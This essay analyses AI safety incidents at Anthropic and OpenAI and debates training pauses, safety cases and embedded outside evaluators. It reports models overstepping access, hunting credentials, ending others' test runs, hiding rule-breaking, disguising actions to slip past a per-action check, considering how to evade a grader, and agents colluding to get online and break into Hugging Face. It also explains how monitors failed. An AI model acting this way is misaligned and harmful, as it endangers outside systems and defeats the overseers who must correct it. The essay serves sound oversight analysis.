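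The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Early versions of the model published internal technical material against a user's wishes and searched for login credentials that staff had chosen not to give it. When a researcher asked the model to end one test run, it also ended everyone else's. In a few cases, it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Anthropic found a few dozen significant incidents through its monitoring and its staff's own experience. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal.

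Anthropic published its account on April 7, six weeks after wider internal use began. If 40 incidents occurred, spread evenly over that time, company-wide use produced about one a day. A small group using the model for a single day would probably have seen none.

Anthropic gives three reasons for missing the behaviour. Its automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and testers would need a great many of them to see behaviour this rare. Only a few people had access, which left out much of the variety of normal use. Finally, having only 24 hours encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

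A longer window would have helped with the last problem, but not with the small number of users. Adding users, however, allows more incidents to happen before staff can respond. Suppose a model causes one serious incident per 200 user-days, and staff need two days to notice and respond. With 20 users, the first incident comes after about ten days, and a second is unlikely before staff respond. With 2,000 users, the first comes within hours, and about 20 more follow before staff respond. A company that wants to widen access quickly should therefore shorten its detection lag first.

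### Warnings in the training transcripts

Anthropic also had evidence from the huge number of tasks the model had already done during reinforcement learning. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

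The table combines rates from this review with one from the monitoring of internal use. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining more access than the task allowed, in training | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Trying to get past network restrictions, in training | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Succeeding in getting past them, in training | 0.01% | 30,000 |
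| Clearly covering up wrongdoing, in internal coding work | Below one in a million | More than 3 million |

A sample of 300,000 training episodes would contain about 30 successful attempts to get past network restrictions, so the review was large enough to find this behaviour. But Anthropic says it wasn't clear how the cheating it saw in training would carry over to real use.

The cover-ups were much harder to find. Even a sample of 300,000 ordinary coding transcripts would have had at most about a one in four chance of containing one. Testers can improve those odds by creating situations where a cover-up is tempting, but they have to think of those situations first.

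Reading transcripts also can't reveal what a model considers but doesn't write down, however large the sample. By examining the model's internal activity, Anthropic found a few training episodes in which the model considered how a grader would judge its work but didn't write this down. In one case, it considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents. It reports that the final model still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake, but that the company hasn't seen the same severe behaviour. It planned to repeat the pre-deployment check for future models, with more tests inside the tools that staff use. It also planned to rehearse the check on an earlier snapshot, which takes little extra work and lets testers fix broken tests before the 24 hours begin.

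### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use the model under monitoring after it had gone through the existing tests. The account doesn't give how long the tests or the internal use lasted.

The tests had not detected the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction and reported back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit a public entry. It spent an hour finding a way to submit one. In a 30-minute test, it would have looked as harmless as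 earlier models, which is a small-scale example of the serial-time problem.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Developers can undo what a model has learned by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but this does not retract work the model has already published.

In another case, both monitoring and testing failed. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised its actions after an automated check blocked it. The model openly told the user about this. The check failed because it evaluated each action separately, and each could look acceptable by itself.

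OpenAI paused access after monitoring of internal use revealed these problems. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over longer runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole history of a task and can pause the session and alert the user.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that everything they missed was low-severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no successful serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

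The replay is weaker evidence than the weeks of use that followed. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so replaying them was not an independent test. The model may also act differently each time. If it repeats a bad action in 30% of replays, replaying 20 situations once each tests the monitor on only about six bad actions. Replaying each situation 50 times would give about 300, and copies of the model could run these replays in parallel.

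OpenAI assigned the severity ratings itself, and one looks too low. One action rated low-severity, which the safeguards missed, would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if the command hadn't timed out.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the same day its staff found evidence that other agents in its tests had broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

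Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and mainly responsible for the incident.

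A group of OpenAI agents was supposed to work on separate tasks without internet access, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, got online, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, one person would need 29 working weeks to read them.

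Faulty tasks contributed to the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had seen earlier signs:

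| Date | Event | Days before OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message system, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue | 23 |
| July 5 | Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of the shared service, which they take offline | 15 |
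| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after making repairs | 13 |
| July 11 | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 9 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | 4 |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads to a new investigation | 1 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 0 |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected its own data.

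The break-in was detected nine days after it began, but people at OpenAI had seen parts of the underlying behaviour almost eight weeks before they made the connection. On July 5, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand how significant the messages between agents were. Recording more activity would not have helped much if nobody with the authority to stop the test understood the existing records.

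OpenAI's repairs after July 5 closed the routes that agents had used, but the company had already trained the research model while those routes were open. By July 8, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and were back on the internet. OpenAI thinks the earlier training probably made this kind of improvised cooperation more likely. After a leak like this, developers need to check what the model learned from it as well as repair the environment.

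The message system also undermined the common assumptions that copies run in parallel are independent trials and that adding copies doesn't extend serial time. Statistical bounds on failure rates require independent trials, and 1,200 agents that share their findings aren't independent. Agents also left information that others picked up in later test runs, so the attack could develop over several runs even though each agent's run was limited.

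OpenAI later reviewed millions of past training and test runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, which a count of all cases would not have shown.

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring to training and test runs. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the choice made on June 27, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

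The company claims that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made that judgement already knowing what to look for. Staff received two alerts before the break-in, and neither prevented it. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the better monitors, as long as false alarms don't become so common that staff ignore the rule.

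OpenAI also notes that its customers get safeguards that these tests lacked. In early experiments, adding its usual product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This result is more reassuring about the products than about tests, because measuring a model's full ability requires turning some of those safeguards off.

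### Companies reporting on themselves

Most information about these cases comes from the companies involved. Their accounts are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, especially when the admission is embarrassing. Anthropic, for example, had little reason to falsely report that its new safety check missed the worst behaviour.

Case reports are much poorer evidence of how common such failures are. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. If one finds and publishes 60 of them and the other finds and publishes ten, the more careful company appears six times as dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Such incidents may have become more frequent, or companies may have started looking for them.

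Outside reviews help, but a company can limit what they cover. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report alongside a 91-page analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack but none of the warnings in May and June, so the evidence about the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

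The accounts also don't show whether a one-week check of Claude Mythos Preview would have caught its reckless behaviour or missed it for the same reasons as the 24-hour check. Anthropic could measure the value of a longer window directly by giving the same early version for a week to testers who hadn't heard about the incidents. The testers would need a new set of internal tasks.

### Stopping the clock

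When a developer pauses training, the learner stops gaining experience and reviewers can catch up. If training then resumes at the same speed with the same methods, reviewers fall behind again as quickly as before, so the lasting benefit of a pause depends on what changes during it.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. During the pause, it isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring.

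OpenAI let some research resume under the new controls while other work waited for changes. It did not end all training and use of the research model until July 25, five days after it connected its agents to Hugging Face. On July 29, it shut down one more version from the same family that was still in use.

The August changes did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

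This time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired environments before training resumed. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways out, which the company then fixed. OpenAI says they found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. Testers can benefit from acceleration too, because fast agents can do a lot of searching for weaknesses in 11 days.

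OpenAI's account of the fixes still needs an outside check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on October 22.

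### The case against slowing down

The most immediate objection is expense. OpenAI says its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the hack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

Some of the delay recurs with every training run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If running the model accounted for all the computing in a ten-week training run, monitoring would extend the run to twelve weeks on the same hardware, adding as much delay as the August pause. The actual delay is shorter because some of the computing goes to updating the weights, and monitoring doesn't add to that part.

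A company that slows down alone may also fall behind its competitors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts two such companies in its title. If the most cautious company falls behind, the leading models may come from companies that test less. This risk is a good reason to agree on common rules, but a weaker argument against short pauses. A two-week delay is unlikely to decide which company leads, and an uncontrolled model can cause a longer one.

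Pauses can also delay safety research, because researchers need to run the same models to study them. OpenAI tried to limit this by moving safety work to the new environments first. There is also a case for continuing limited use of a model under close monitoring, since the worst behaviour of both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in use, and keeping the models from everyone would have delayed its discovery. This does not justify continuing to train at full speed.

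A pause is hardest to defend when it ends before anyone knows whether the repair worked. In early July, OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests for about two days, and agents were online again the day after the tests restarted. The September pause was better designed because OpenAI tested its repairs by attacking them before resuming. Developers should decide in advance what evidence would end a pause, and stay paused until they have collected it.

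### Making the case for a training run

In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run until smaller ones could provide more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power present this kind of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers could write one before starting or continuing a training run.

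Such a document might claim that the model can't reach the internet from its training environment, and that staff would notice and stop it within an hour if it did. Each claim would need its own evidence. To support the first, the developer could report how long a team of attacking agents had tried to get out. To support the second, it could stage escapes without warning the staff on duty, then time their response. Reviewers could then argue about specific claims rather than whether the run is safe in general.

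A safety case for a training run also has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Smaller runs provide useful evidence, but behaviour can change with scale and during the run itself. OpenAI's o3 became far more likely to break a promise for reward between an early checkpoint and a late one, so a case based on the early checkpoint would soon have been out of date. The case therefore needs to state what would make it invalid, such as a rise in cheating or a new kind of training task.

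Monitoring would then have to be fast enough to detect when one of those conditions occurs. In a run that lasts only a few days, the developer might have to plan stops or train more slowly.

### Evaluators inside the company

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in accepting it. One response is to use embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with much of the access employees have. They could follow a model throughout its development instead of receiving it a few days before release.

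In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access for this purpose. Anthropic wants evaluators to publish their evidence and conclusions about risks without revealing information that would help attackers or competitors.

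CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

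Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels, and evaluators at the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing one part of Anthropic's August risk report.

Six people can't read much of what a large AI company produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that something will always go unreviewed. If each of the six spent 40 hours a week reading training transcripts, at five minutes per transcript, together they would read 2,880 a week. A random sample of that size would have only about a 25% chance of including a behaviour as rare as Claude Mythos Preview's successful attempts to get past network restrictions.

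Embedded evaluators can examine what the company's monitors flagged, plant known faults to test those monitors, and ask what staff did about earlier warnings. Reading transcripts at random would be a poor use of their time. At OpenAI in June, the useful question would have been why a test was still running after a security alert. Someone with access to the incident log could have asked that without reading any transcripts.

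Outside evaluators' independence is less certain than their access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but AI companies still choose who evaluates them. Shortly before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish in a timely way, and that evaluators disclose any limits on their access. Private interviews seem particularly valuable because an employee may know about a warning that never reached a formal report.

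OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because it doesn't give the assessors employee-level access. OpenAI presents the arrangement as a first phase, so that access could still come later.
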